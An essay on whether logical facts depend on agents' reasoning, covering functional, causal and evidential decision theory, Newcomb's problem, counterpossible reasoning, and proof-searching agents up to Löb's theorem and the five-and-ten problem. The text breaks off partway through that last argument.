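# Whether logical facts depend on the reasoning of agents: constructivism in decision theory

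## Decisions as outputs of computations, and the puzzle they raise

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Since the late 1960s, philosophers have argued over cases in which an agent's choice matches something else, such as another person's choice or an earlier prediction, without causing it. Logical decision theories are a recent family of answers to those cases. An agent who follows one chooses as if the choice determined the output of a mathematical function, and therefore the behaviour of everyone who computes or predicts that function.

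A function's output is a logical fact, meaning one that holds by logic or mathematics alone. Such facts could not have been otherwise, yet the advice seems to let somebody's reasoning settle one. One can treat this as a manner of speaking, or take it literally and hold that the reasoning of agents, or the correspondences among them, partly makes some logical facts what they are. Constructivism is a convenient name for the literal view, although no established school of decision theory uses that name and constructivism in mathematics is an older, separate doctrine. Realism about logic is the opposing view that logical facts hold whatever any agent thinks, proves or decides.

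### A dilemma with a twin

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) opens with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. They are in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason the same way, from the same considerations to the same conclusions. The dollars stand for utility, which includes everything the agent cares about in the outcome, so generosity towards her twin gives her no extra reason to cooperate.

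Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would cause the best expected outcome. An agent who follows it reasons that her choice won't change what happens in the other room. Defecting gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if her twin cooperates, and $1,000 instead of nothing if her twin defects. She gains $1,000 either way, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000.

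On evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. She therefore cooperates, since learning that she had cooperated would be excellent news, because her twin would almost certainly have cooperated too, while learning that she had defected would be bad news. CDT and EDT differ in which probabilities the agent uses. According to *Tournament Decision Theory*, CDT uses her initial, unconditional credences about her causal situation, and EDT uses her credences conditional on the act. In the twin case, a causal theorist evaluates both acts with the same probability that the twin cooperates, while an evidential theorist uses a high probability when evaluating cooperation and a low one when evaluating defection.

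Functional decision theory (FDT), the member of the logical family that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, has the agent evaluate the possible outputs of her decision function rather than her physical acts. Her decision function is the mathematical function that leads from her beliefs, goals and observations to an action. She should choose the output that would give the best outcome, counting everything that depends on that output. She reasons roughly that the same course of thought is under way in both rooms. If it ends in cooperation, both players cooperate and she gets $1,000,000, and if it ends in defection, both defect and she gets $1,000. The first is better, so, in the words Yudkowsky and Soares give her, "this course of reasoning hereby concludes *cooperate*."

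People use the word "hereby" when a sentence brings about what it reports, as in "I hereby resign". An agent who applies the word to her own reasoning treats the conclusion as something she brings about. She thus goes a step further than the evidential theorist, who also cooperates, but only because cooperation would be good news.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) simplify the case further in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Their players are two identical deterministic agents, each of whom knows that the other is identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates. The causal theorist calculates an expected value of 2*p* for cooperating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting, and so defects whatever *p* is. The arithmetic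 is correct, but one can dispute the assumption that *p* stays fixed while the agent's own act varies, because identical deterministic agents cannot reach the outcomes worth 3 and 0. The two acts are logically connected but causally separate, and many decision theorists hold that defection is still rational because, on their view, only the causal separation matters.

### Newcomb's problem, and a case of mere correlation

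The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before leaving, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box.

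Let *p* now be the probability that box B is full. The causal theorist values one-boxing at *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 more, so she takes both boxes. The evidential theorist, provided she is not already certain of what she will do, uses the probabilities conditional on each choice. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only box B.

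An agent who follows FDT reaches the same two figures by different reasoning. To predict well, the predictor needs an accurate model of the agent's decision function. The function's output therefore affects both the prediction and the agent's action, so when the agent imagines a different output, she imagines both being different. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the twin dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure. One can see why under FDT, because the predictor's model is something like a twin of the agent.

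Causal theorists accept that one-boxers leave richer. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, quotes a reply from James Joyce, a prominent defender of CDT. Joyce says that a two-boxer may well wish she were the type of person for whom predictors fill boxes. He argues that because she isn't, the $1,000 was the most she was ever going to get, so it was reasonable to take it. On this view, the one-boxer had better options but did not choose better among them.

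In the contrasting smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion independently causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, so smokers get cancer more often even though smoking is harmless. EDT in its simple form favours refraining, because refraining is evidence that a person doesn't have the lesion. CDT and FDT favour smoking, because refraining wouldn't prevent cancer and the lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of anyone's reasoning.

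### Why the output could not have been otherwise

A mathematical function pairs each input with exactly one output. Addition pairs 6288 and 1048 with 7336. No change in the world could make it pair them with 7337, because a rule that did so would not be addition. The same is true of a decision function, however complicated. If it outputs cooperation for a certain input, it does so "of logical necessity", as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, and there is no possible world in which it outputs defection for that input.

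This necessity applies only to the fact that the function, given this input, has this output. A particular person who cooperates on a particular afternoon might not have done so. She might have been born with other goals, or a cosmic ray might have struck her brain at the wrong moment. It is an ordinary contingent fact that her brain computes this function, just as it is contingent that the machine on a desk is an adding machine.

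Suppose two calculators of different designs, on opposite sides of the globe, both compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number, though not certain, since either machine may be faulty. She can infer this even though no signal passes between the machines.

Two calculators can agree without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of industrial history, so Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the second one on the far side of the universe, built by aliens who worked out arithmetic for themselves. The displays still agree, because both machines compute the same function. This differs from a coincidence, such as both calculators being pink, because the second would still be pink if the first had been green. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the answers subjunctive dependence, meaning that each machine's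 behaviour depends on the function, whether or not either machine affects the other.

FDT treats the twins as two calculators working on a harder sum, which seems right for predicting what they will do. But the agent in the dilemma thinks she is settling something, whereas nobody thinks a calculator settles what 6288 and 1048 add up to.

### Three claims that are hard to hold together

The puzzle comes from putting the following claims side by side.

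1. The agent's choice is the output of a fixed function.
2. That output is necessary: on this input, the function could not have had any other.
3. The agent decides what the output will be.

Each looks reasonable alone, but they are hard to reconcile, because deciding seems to require more than one open option, and here only one option was ever possible. According to Arbital, all but one of the outputs that the agent considers are logically impossible, as impossible as 2 + 2 being 5. The agent just doesn't know yet which ones.

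In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) raises the same question about computer programs. If a program takes no inputs, its code alone determines its output. Newcomb's problem can be written as such a program, which runs the agent's code once to fill the boxes and again to make the choice. The program's code then determines the agent's winnings before she has considered anything, so what is left for her to control?

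A causal decision theorist can deny that her choice is a function's output. She may say that she chooses a physical act, such as closing her hand on a box, and that when she imagines acting otherwise, she imagines a change in a physical variable, not in an algorithm. Arbital concedes that this reply is available. The reply is consistent, but it has a drawback in the twin's case, where the agent must imagine her own hand moving differently while an exact duplicate's hand stays where it was.

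It also does not remove the difficulty entirely. As Soares and Fallenstein observe, a deterministic agent in a deterministic world will select exactly one action, and it is unclear at first what it means to ask what would happen if it selected another. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize that the causal theorist imagines acts that determinism rules out, just as the functional theorist imagines outputs that logic rules out. They argue that if it is a delusion to think that one controls the output of one's function, it is equally a delusion for a deterministic agent to think that she controls her act.

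The parallel has force, but it is not exact. A deterministic agent would have acted differently if the distant past had been slightly different, so she does the other thing in some possible worlds, and we can at least try to describe them. But the function gives the same output on the same input in every possible world. An agent who follows FDT therefore has to consider a counterpossible, a conditional about what would be true if something impossible were true. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the main drawback of their theory compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of such conditionals.

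It is hard to deny that a function's output is necessary if a function with a different output is simply a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares find that the agent cannot avoid the problem by asking instead what would happen if she ran some other decision function. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the function she in fact runs. To work out what would be in the box, she must still suppose something impossible, that the predictor's model of that function had produced a different output.

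The online essay *Decisions are not about changing the world* rejects, or at least deflates, the remaining claim, that the agent decides. It says "making a decision" is only an emotionally comfortable description of learning which possible world is actual. On this view, the agent finds out what her function outputs much as one reads a display. This removes the conflict, but it overlooks that the agent, unlike a spectator, cannot wait for the output and then read it, because her own thinking is the process that produces it.

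Nesov's own answer is based on this difference. An agent usually cannot infer in advance whether statements about its decision are true, but "it can determine their truth any way it likes", and from there it can work out what else would be true. Whether this solves the puzzle depends on whether "determine" means finding out if a statement is true or making it true.

### Three readings of "this depends on my reasoning"

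Suppose an agent's decision function yields cooperation in the twin dilemma. This is a logical fact, and the agent says that it depends on her reasoning. She might mean at least three things.

On the epistemic reading, the dependence is only a feature of how she deliberates. She supposes that her function yields cooperation, then that it yields defection, and compares the results. One of these suppositions is impossible, but she does not know which, so both are useful to her. Similarly, someone who has never factored 91 can suppose that it is prime and conclude that 91 square tiles would then form no rectangle except a single row. The supposition helps him think even though 91 is 7 × 13.

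Yudkowsky and Soares often write in this spirit. They compare an agent's hypothetical scenarios to notes on scratch paper, treating them as tools for evaluating actions and not as independently existing worlds. Arbital also treats the scenarios as acts of imagination, but requires that an agent who imagines 91 to be prime imagine it prime everywhere. Likewise, in the twins' case, an agent who imagines her function yielding defection should imagine it doing so in both rooms. The epistemic reading requires no new metaphysical commitments, so a realist can accept it. It leaves open why some ways of imagining an impossibility should guide action better than others.

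On the explanatory reading, the fact is as fixed as any other piece of mathematics, and the reasoning explains why it is as it is. A chess program with no random element works the same way. Its code and the position together determine its move, say a queen sacrifice, before anybody switches the computer on. Even so, the reason for the move is that the search finds a forced mate after the sacrifice and nothing as good elsewhere. Similarly, the agent's function yields cooperation because the comparison of $1,000,000 with $1,000 favours cooperating. This is a non-causal "because", like the one in "91 is composite because it is 7 times 13", where one fact explains the other even though neither could have been otherwise.

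A realist can also accept this reading, but may ask whether the fact is explained by the agent's reasoning as a particular event or by the abstract sequence of steps, which would lead to the same result if she had never been born. If the abstract sequence explains the fact, then her thinking is one instance of that sequence and her twin's thinking is another. The fact would then depend on her reasoning in a weaker sense than she probably had in mind when she said "my".

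On the constitutive reading, or constructivism, the fact about what a decision function outputs is incomplete until the reasoning completes it. Similarly, if nothing else in a novel settles whether the detective is left-handed, there is no answer until the novelist decides. On this view, before the agent or her twin has finished reasoning, it is not yet fully the case that their function yields cooperation, or that it yields defection. Constructivists must explain how a fact that agents help to complete can also be necessary, which the other readings do not require. Unless they extend the view to all of arithmetic, they must also explain why the output of a decision function differs in this respect from 6288 + 1048.

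The readings disagree about inputs that are never used. Suppose that nobody ever puts the twins in their rooms and that nobody works through the problem. On the epistemic reading, the decision function still has an output for that case. The same is true on the explanatory reading, at least if abstract steps can explain an output without anyone carrying them out. On the constitutive reading, the function does not have an output for that case, or does not completely have one.

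Yudkowsky and Soares do not commit to constructivism. They speak of a function that both twins implement, but add in a footnote that this is only to simplify the exposition and that they remain agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations and logical objects. Their advice does not require them to take a position, because an agent will cooperate with her twin so long as she supposes that both outputs change together. She may regard that supposition as an aid to calculation, as a guide to what explains what, or as a description of something not yet settled. She takes home the same $1,000,000 in each case, so the payoff is not evidence for any one of these interpretations over the others.

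## How functional decision theory lets a logical fact vary with a decision

An agent who follows FDT compares what would happen if her decision function had different outputs. To do so, she needs to know what else would change with the output. Her twin's move would change, and so would a good prediction of her own move, but the weather wouldn't. The relation of subjunctive dependence is supposed to distinguish what would change from what wouldn't.

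### What depends on a function

Yudkowsky and Soares define the relation by saying that when two physical systems are computing the same function, their behaviours "subjunctively depend" upon that function. Strictly, then, both twins depend on the function rather than on each other.

They treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. In their example, a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, so her writing depends causally on the display. They say it also depends subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the display had been different. This example fits the word "subjunctive" better than the definition, since someone can copy digits without doing any addition. In practice they seem to rely on a looser test of whether one thing would be different if the other were.

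The looser test excludes coincidences, such as two calculators both being pink, but also some correlations that are reliable enough to use for prediction. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares wrote with Ben Levinstein, describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor goes by eye colour alone. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this also takes both boxes, because the prediction would be the same whatever she concluded.

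A predictor who does model the agent usually computes a function close to hers but not identical, and it is hard to say how close it must be for subjunctive dependence to hold. Where the relation does hold, Yudkowsky and Soares use it just as a causal theorist uses causation. A follower of CDT imagines a different act and its different effects, while a follower of FDT imagines a different output and differences in everything that subjunctively depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares also put the contrast in terms of types and tokens. The word "cat" printed twice is one type with two tokens. The causal theorist imagines a change in one token, her own act on this occasion, while the functional theorist imagines a change in the type.

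### The formula

EDT, CDT and FDT have the same form. For each act, the agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the utility of each by its probability in a hypothetical scenario where she performs the act, and adds up the results. She then chooses the act with the highest total. The theories differ only in how she constructs the hypothetical scenario.

For CDT, Yudkowsky and Soares use the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. The formula is:

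CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax*ₐ* E[*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*]

*P* is the agent's probability distribution, which gives her degree of belief in each combination of values of the variables. *G* is the graph, *x* is what she has observed, and Obs is the variable for her observations. Act is the variable for her physical act, *a* is a particular act she might perform, and *V* is the utility of the outcome. E[*V* | …] is the expected value of *V* under the conditions after the bar, and argmax*ₐ* is the *a* that makes this expected value largest.

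To carry out do(Act = *a*), the agent sets the Act node to *a*, recalculates every node she can reach from it by following arrows, and leaves the rest unchanged. This differs from learning that Act = *a*. Someone who learns that a barometer has fallen should expect rain, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand has no new reason to expect it.

FDT requires *P* to include variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. One of them might stand for 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336. Another stands for the output of FDT itself when it runs on this agent's own inputs. Call that variable *F*. There are then two ways to write the theory, one that conditions on the output and one that intervenes on it:

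FDT(*P*, *x*) = argmax*ₐ* E[*V* | *F* = *a*]

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax*ₐ* E[*V* | do(*F* = *a*)]

In the conditioning version, the agent takes it as given that her function outputs *a* and updates her other beliefs accordingly, much as an evidential theorist does with an act. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some functional decision theorists hope for this version, but do not adopt it themselves. The obstacle is that the probability of B given A is usually defined as the probability of both divided by the probability of A. If A is logically false and the agent's beliefs respect logic, A has probability zero, so the probability of B given A is undefined.

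Yudkowsky and Soares also write a more general formula with an operator called "true", which would turn *P* into the beliefs appropriate to a scenario where some logical sentence holds. For example, it would give the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. They admit they don't know how to define the operator. A similar operator on Arbital is also unfinished. The defence given there is that many writers on CDT have simply taken causal counterfactuals as self-evident, so FDT is no more informal than their version of CDT. That is fair to those writers, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence.

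So they use the intervening version. The graph *G* now has to record logical influences as well as causal ones, and the agent treats *F* like any other node, setting it to *a* and following the arrows. This replaces an impossible supposition with a routine operation on the graph, but the graph has to be supplied first. They call working out its structure perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

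The formula also clarifies what it means for a logical fact to vary with a decision. The function has only one possible output, but the node *F* can take several values because it belongs to the agent's model and she has not finished computing the output. The formula does not imply that she varies the function when she varies the node.

The model contains a variable for the output of a calculation that uses the model. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the worry that this is circular by arguing that the agent needs only a name for the output, not its value. A theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

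### Newcomb's problem, node by node

In the functional theorist's graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from *F* to Act and from *F* to Prediction. Prediction also depends on whether the predictor is accurate this time, which has a probability of 0.99. Box B depends on Prediction, and the payoff depends on Act and Box B.

To evaluate one-boxing, the agent performs do(*F* = one-box), which sets Act to one-boxing with certainty. The predictor foresees this with probability 0.99, so box B is full with probability 0.99 and the expected payoff of one-boxing is $990,000.

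To evaluate two-boxing, she performs do(*F* = two-box). Act becomes two-boxing, and box B is full only if the predictor made a mistake, which has probability 0.01. The expected value of two-boxing is then $11,000, as it was for the evidential theorist, so she takes only box B.

Suppose a follower of CDT expects that she will two-box, and therefore thinks there is a 1% chance that the box is full. Her graph has no arrow from Act to Prediction, so do(Act = one-box) leaves that probability at 1%. She values one-boxing at $10,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. The follower of FDT agrees about two-boxing but values one-boxing at $980,000 more, only because she lets the prediction change in her hypothetical scenario.

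A follower of FDT who is almost certain that she will one-box, and so about 99% sure that the million is there, still doesn't take the other box as well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she has to evaluate two-boxing by imagining that her function outputs it, and in that scenario the million is probably not there. They compare this to imagining that Fermat's last theorem is false, in which case we should expect elliptic curves to have different properties too. She doesn't believe that any signal travels back in time to the predictor.

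They also criticize the causal theorist's hypothetical scenario, in which the act differs but the prediction stays the same. They argue that this is like imagining that a well-functioning calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. But this comparison is inexact in the same way as their parallel with determinism, because a faulty calculator is possible and a different sum is not. The better argument for FDT is that its scenarios preserve the link between act and prediction, which is part of the problem's description.

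A follower of FDT reasons this way even in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. If a follower of CDT sees the million, she conditions on what she sees and takes both boxes. A follower of FDT instead uses what she sees to choose which node to intervene on, so she sets the output of her function for the input "full". If she would two-box on seeing box B empty, one-boxing on seeing it full is worth $990,010 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. She therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, even though in her scenario for two-boxing the million in front of her is probably not there.

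### Why the same agent smokes

In the smoking lesion problem, 99% of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, and so do 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. The evidential and causal theorists can reuse their models of Newcomb's problem, with refraining in place of one-boxing and survival in place of the full box. The functional theorist cannot, because her graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from *F* to Prediction. The lesion case has no corresponding arrow, since whether a cancer develops does not depend on what her decision function outputs.

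The lesion complicates the graph by making people love smoking. Agents with and without it have different utilities, so they give FDT different inputs, and the graph needs one node, *F*ₛ, for the smoking-lover's output and another, *F*ᵣ, for the other agent's. The lesion determines which output controls the act, and the agent cannot tell by introspection which one she is computing.

Suppose that she does have the lesion, though she doesn't know it. Let *p* be her probability that she has it, and let *q* be her probability that *F*ᵣ is smoking. Survival contributes $10,000 to the expected value if she has the lesion and $990,000 if she doesn't. When she sets *F*ₛ to smoking and then to refraining, she gets:

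Smoke: *p*($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*)($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

Refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*)($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

Smoking is worth *p* × $1,000 more than refraining. If *p* is one half and *q* is zero, for instance, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining $500,000. The $1,000 is multiplied by *p* because *F*ₛ controls what she does only if she has the lesion. Neither intervention changes *p*, so she smokes.

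The example shows that FDT doesn't treat every correlation as something the agent controls. The formula doesn't determine which ones it does; Yudkowsky and Soares specified that in the graph by drawing one arrow and omitting another. They also call the problem "badly confused", partly because nobody in a population of evidential theorists would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion.

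### Asking about a different function instead

One might avoid the difficulty of supposing that a fixed function had a different output by supposing instead that the agent ran a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this variant FDT′. An agent who follows it works out how well she would do if she ran each function in a set, and then imitates the best one. Her actual function, *d*, is this procedure, and it is not in the set. She might have run a function other than *d*, so the supposition doesn't seem to involve anything impossible.

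The procedure runs into trouble when the agent applies it to Newcomb's problem. Let *f*₁ be a function that always one-boxes and *f*₂ one that always two-boxes. The predictor modelled *d*, because the agent runs *d*. If she imagines replacing only her own function, the prediction stays the same and *f*₂ comes out $1,000 ahead, which is the causal theorist's answer again. To get FDT's answer, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts *d* predicts as if *d* behaved like *f*₁, which brings back the impossible supposition.

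This argument works if the agent imagines the replacement happening after the predictor has modelled her, but it is less clear that it works if she imagines having been a different kind of agent all along. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, raises a possibility of this sort in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he asks why the agent should not suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". This is an ordinary contingent supposition, since there are possible agents who choose A, and he finds no reason in the paper for supposing a mathematical falsehood instead.

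Some defenders of FDT favour a similar idea, on which decision theory is about which source code one should be running. The question is which program an agent would want to have before the predictor examines it. The program causes both the prediction and the act, so ordinary causal reasoning favours a program that one-boxes. On this reading, FDT is CDT applied one step earlier, to the choice of program, and it does not require supposing that a mathematical function has an output it lacks.

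That is enough for Newcomb's problem, but not for every version of the twin case. An engineer who installs the same program in both players will choose one that cooperates. But suppose the twin's program arose independently, like the alien calculator on the far side of the universe. If the agent had been running different code, her twin's code would have stayed the same, so she would have done better as a defector. FDT still recommends cooperation, because the agent's supposition is about the function itself, wherever anyone computes it. A contingent supposition therefore seems able to replace the counterpossible in some of the cases FDT is meant to cover, but not in all of them.

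Schwarz thinks that the wider supposition leads to bad advice. In a case he calls Procreation, an agent knows that having children would make her life miserable, and she has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she might not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. According to Schwarz, FDT therefore recommends that she have children. If she supposed only that she herself was the kind of agent who remains childless, her father's choice would stay the same and she could avoid the misery. Anyone who wants the supposition to include the independent twin's choice has to explain why it should not also include the father's, or accept the result.

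Yudkowsky rejects the source-code reading, at least on some interpretations, for a different reason. He says that an agent who follows a logical decision theory chooses the outputs of a fixed algorithm, not which algorithm to have. He imagines a being called Alpha who reads agents' source code and rewards only those whose code works by picking the first option in alphabetical order. Alpha punishes agents who reach the same choice by another computation. Anyone who could choose her code before meeting Alpha should choose the alphabetical code. Yudkowsky agrees that this code would be the most useful to have, but he still calls it irrational.

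Applying the source-code reading to every choice also just postpones the original puzzle. If a deterministic procedure with fixed inputs selects the program, that procedure too has only one possible output, and we can ask again what it means to consider the others.

### What defenders say about logic

Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about logical objects, and their view of hypothetical scenarios as scratch paper rather than independent worlds fits the epistemic reading. They add that when an agent changes a variable in her model, the thing it represents stays the same. Applied to *F*, this means that an agent who sets the node to "two-box" changes her model but not the function.

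Topper (2020) takes a similar view in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. If an agent's function *f* yields act *b* in problem *x*, she must still ask what would happen if *f*(*x*) were *c*. Although *f*(*x*) cannot be *c*, Topper regards the question as a conceptual tool. He would judge decision theories by how much utility they produce rather than by whether they make metaphysical sense, and a realist about logic could accept all of this.

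Other statements are harder to read as being only about notes and tools. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares write that the agent controls her algorithm, and therefore also her twin's, because they are the same algorithm. Soares defends even stronger language in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an edited exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to its introduction, some of his positions are stronger than FDT needs.

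Soares points out that a deterministic agent will do only one thing, so a sufficiently full description of her situation contradicts every other "possible" act. He accepts this, arguing that people write a program that compares actions precisely so that it will be contradictory for the program to output a bad one. He claims that "all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions".

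His example is a blackmail letter. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to her. The letter says that he sent it if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she won't pay. So if she would pay, the letter arrives only when there are no termites, and if she would refuse, it arrives only when there are. A follower of EDT pays, since paying would be strong evidence that the house has no termites.

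There are four combinations of letter or no letter with termites or no termites. Because the predictor is accurate, only two of them are consistent with any given policy. Paying makes "letter, no termites" and "no letter, termites" consistent, and refusing makes the other two consistent. Soares tells the agent that she chooses which pair is consistent and which is contradictory. She does not control whether the house has termites. If one house in ten has them, an agent who pays loses $100,900 on average and an agent who refuses loses $100,000, so she should refuse.

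Soares's talk of choosing which situations are contradictory is better understood on the explanatory reading, although it sounds like making logical facts, as constructivism requires. He adds that forcing the contradiction "never works, but it always would've worked". The agent never finds herself in a contradictory world and abolishes it. The predictor, when he works out what she would do, considers a case in which she holds the letter and has no termites, and he finds that she would refuse to pay. Her holding the letter without having termites is inconsistent because an agent who compares the losses in this way refuses. Her reasoning explains the inconsistency in the same way that a chess program's search explains its move.

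Yudkowsky's wording is the closest to constructivism. In his example, a being called Omega offers an agent $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago logically implied that she would raise her hand now. Someone else will pay her $1,000 if she keeps it still. A causal decision theorist who learns of the offer only now keeps her hand still because she can't affect the past. A logical decision theorist raises her hand. Yudkowsky describes her as controlling and determining a logical fact about the past without changing it. Neither her source code nor any logical fact changes over time. The fact was true all along, but it is true "logically-because" it gives her the highest payoff among all the logical facts "that could've been".

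The expression "logically-because" belongs to the explanatory reading. So does the claim that the fact was true all along, which is hard to combine with the constitutive idea that it was incomplete until the agent had finished reasoning. The words "could've been" are harder to interpret. They may mean that the function could really have had another output, which contradicts the necessity of logical facts, or only that the agent had not yet ruled out other outputs, which a realist can accept. Yudkowsky doesn't say which he means, and the advice is the same either way.

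Soares gives a different account of what determines the outcome in his *Notes on Can you control the past*, addressed to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In Newcomb's problem, he says, the box is full because "The Algorithm" one-boxes, and that algorithm is only part of him. Suppose you use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bet on the result. Later, he uses another calculator to find out whether 1331 is prime, which includes the same check. He thinks it would be odd to say that his longer calculation caused your bet. In the same way, when two players reason alike in a simple game, the calculation they share controls both of them, and neither player controls the other.

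This version of the explanatory reading gives the individual agent the least credit, since the explanation lies in an abstract procedure and her own thinking is one instance of it. Carlsmith asks Soares whether he controls the algorithm's output. Soares answers that it is the other way round, because however hard he tries, he cannot make his decision theory recommend two-boxing. He is less strict about people who are undecided between decision theories. Their choice depends on their personality and the arguments they happen to have heard, so much more of the person is part of the procedure. He won't quibble with anyone who says that such people determine their algorithm's output.

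## Agents whose proofs settle what they do

Nobody can write down the algorithm an undecided person follows, so it is hard to say how much of her belongs to it. But when the agent is a computer program, we can write down all of the agent and its world, and then prove what the agent will do.

Most of the programs that researchers have studied for this purpose follow updateless decision theory (UDT), a logical decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation. It evaluates each policy by supposing that its algorithm outputs that policy. In the cases below, the agent observes nothing before it acts, so a policy is a single act.

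### A program that looks for proofs about itself

In 2010 the programmer Vladimir Slepnev described an agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. There are two programs. The world program computes a payoff, and at some point it runs the agent program, which returns a number that stands for an act. The agent has the source code of both programs, including its own. It works in three steps:

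1. Search, up to a fixed length, for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent outputs *a*, the world outputs *u*".
2. Among the statements it has proved, find the one with the largest *u*.
3. Output the *a* in that statement.

The proofs start from the axioms of a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs, so a claim about what a program outputs is a claim of arithmetic. Logicians say that a system "proves" a statement when a proof from its axioms exists, even if nobody has found it.

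Newcomb's problem can be written as a world program that runs the agent twice, once to fill box B and again to make the choice. The agent outputs 1 to one-box and 2 to two-box. Both runs return the same number, so two theorems follow from the world's code, whatever the agent's code is: if the agent outputs 1, the world outputs 1,000,000, and if the agent outputs 2, the world outputs 1,000. The agent proves both, outputs 1 and gets the million.

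In a formal proof, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Since the agent one-boxes, "if it two-boxes, it gets $1,000" and "if it two-boxes, it gets $50,000,000" are both true. Why doesn't the agent prove the second statement and two-box?

Suppose the agent found such a proof. It would output 2, the world would output 1,000, and arithmetic would have proved something false. So if arithmetic is sound (proves only truths), the agent never finds such a proof. The agent can't use this argument to work out its own choice, because the argument assumes that arithmetic is sound, and by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove even its own consistency. Slepnev's agent therefore knows all of its own code but never proves that one of the two acts is impossible for it. He says that the theorem with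 the highest payoff must be correct "because the agent makes its premise true by outputting A".

That guarantee covers only the act the agent chooses. One commenter on the post imagines a search that finds a payoff of 5 for act 1 and 1,000 for act 2. The agent takes act 2 and gets 1,000, but the argument doesn't show that it would have got 5 by taking act 1.

### Löb's theorem

An agent that searches for proofs in a slightly different way can go badly wrong, for reasons that involve a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". One might expect arithmetic to prove □P → P for every statement P, since this seems to express no more than confidence in its own proofs. Löb showed that it does so only for statements it can prove anyway. If a system proves that P would be true if it were provable, the system proves P. In symbols:

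□(□P → P) → □P

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any P, let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ is provable, then P". For a case where P is about cooperation, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) paraphrases such a sentence as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." Assume that the system proves □P → P. The proof then goes as follows.

1. Suppose Ψ is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. From these two things it can prove P. So if Ψ is provable, P is provable.
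2. By assumption, if P is provable, P is true. So if Ψ is provable, P is true.
3. This is exactly what Ψ says. The system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it has now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ is provable, P follows by step 2, and the system has proved P.

### Taking $5 instead of $10

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) applies the theorem to an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The world program outputs whatever the agent outputs. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I output 5 the world outputs *x*, and if I output 10 the world outputs *y*", where *x* is greater than *y*. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. This seems safe because the $10 bill is worth more.

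Let S be the statement that if the agent outputs 5, the world outputs 5, and if the agent outputs 10, the world outputs 0.

1. Suppose S is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.
2. The world then outputs 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not output 10.
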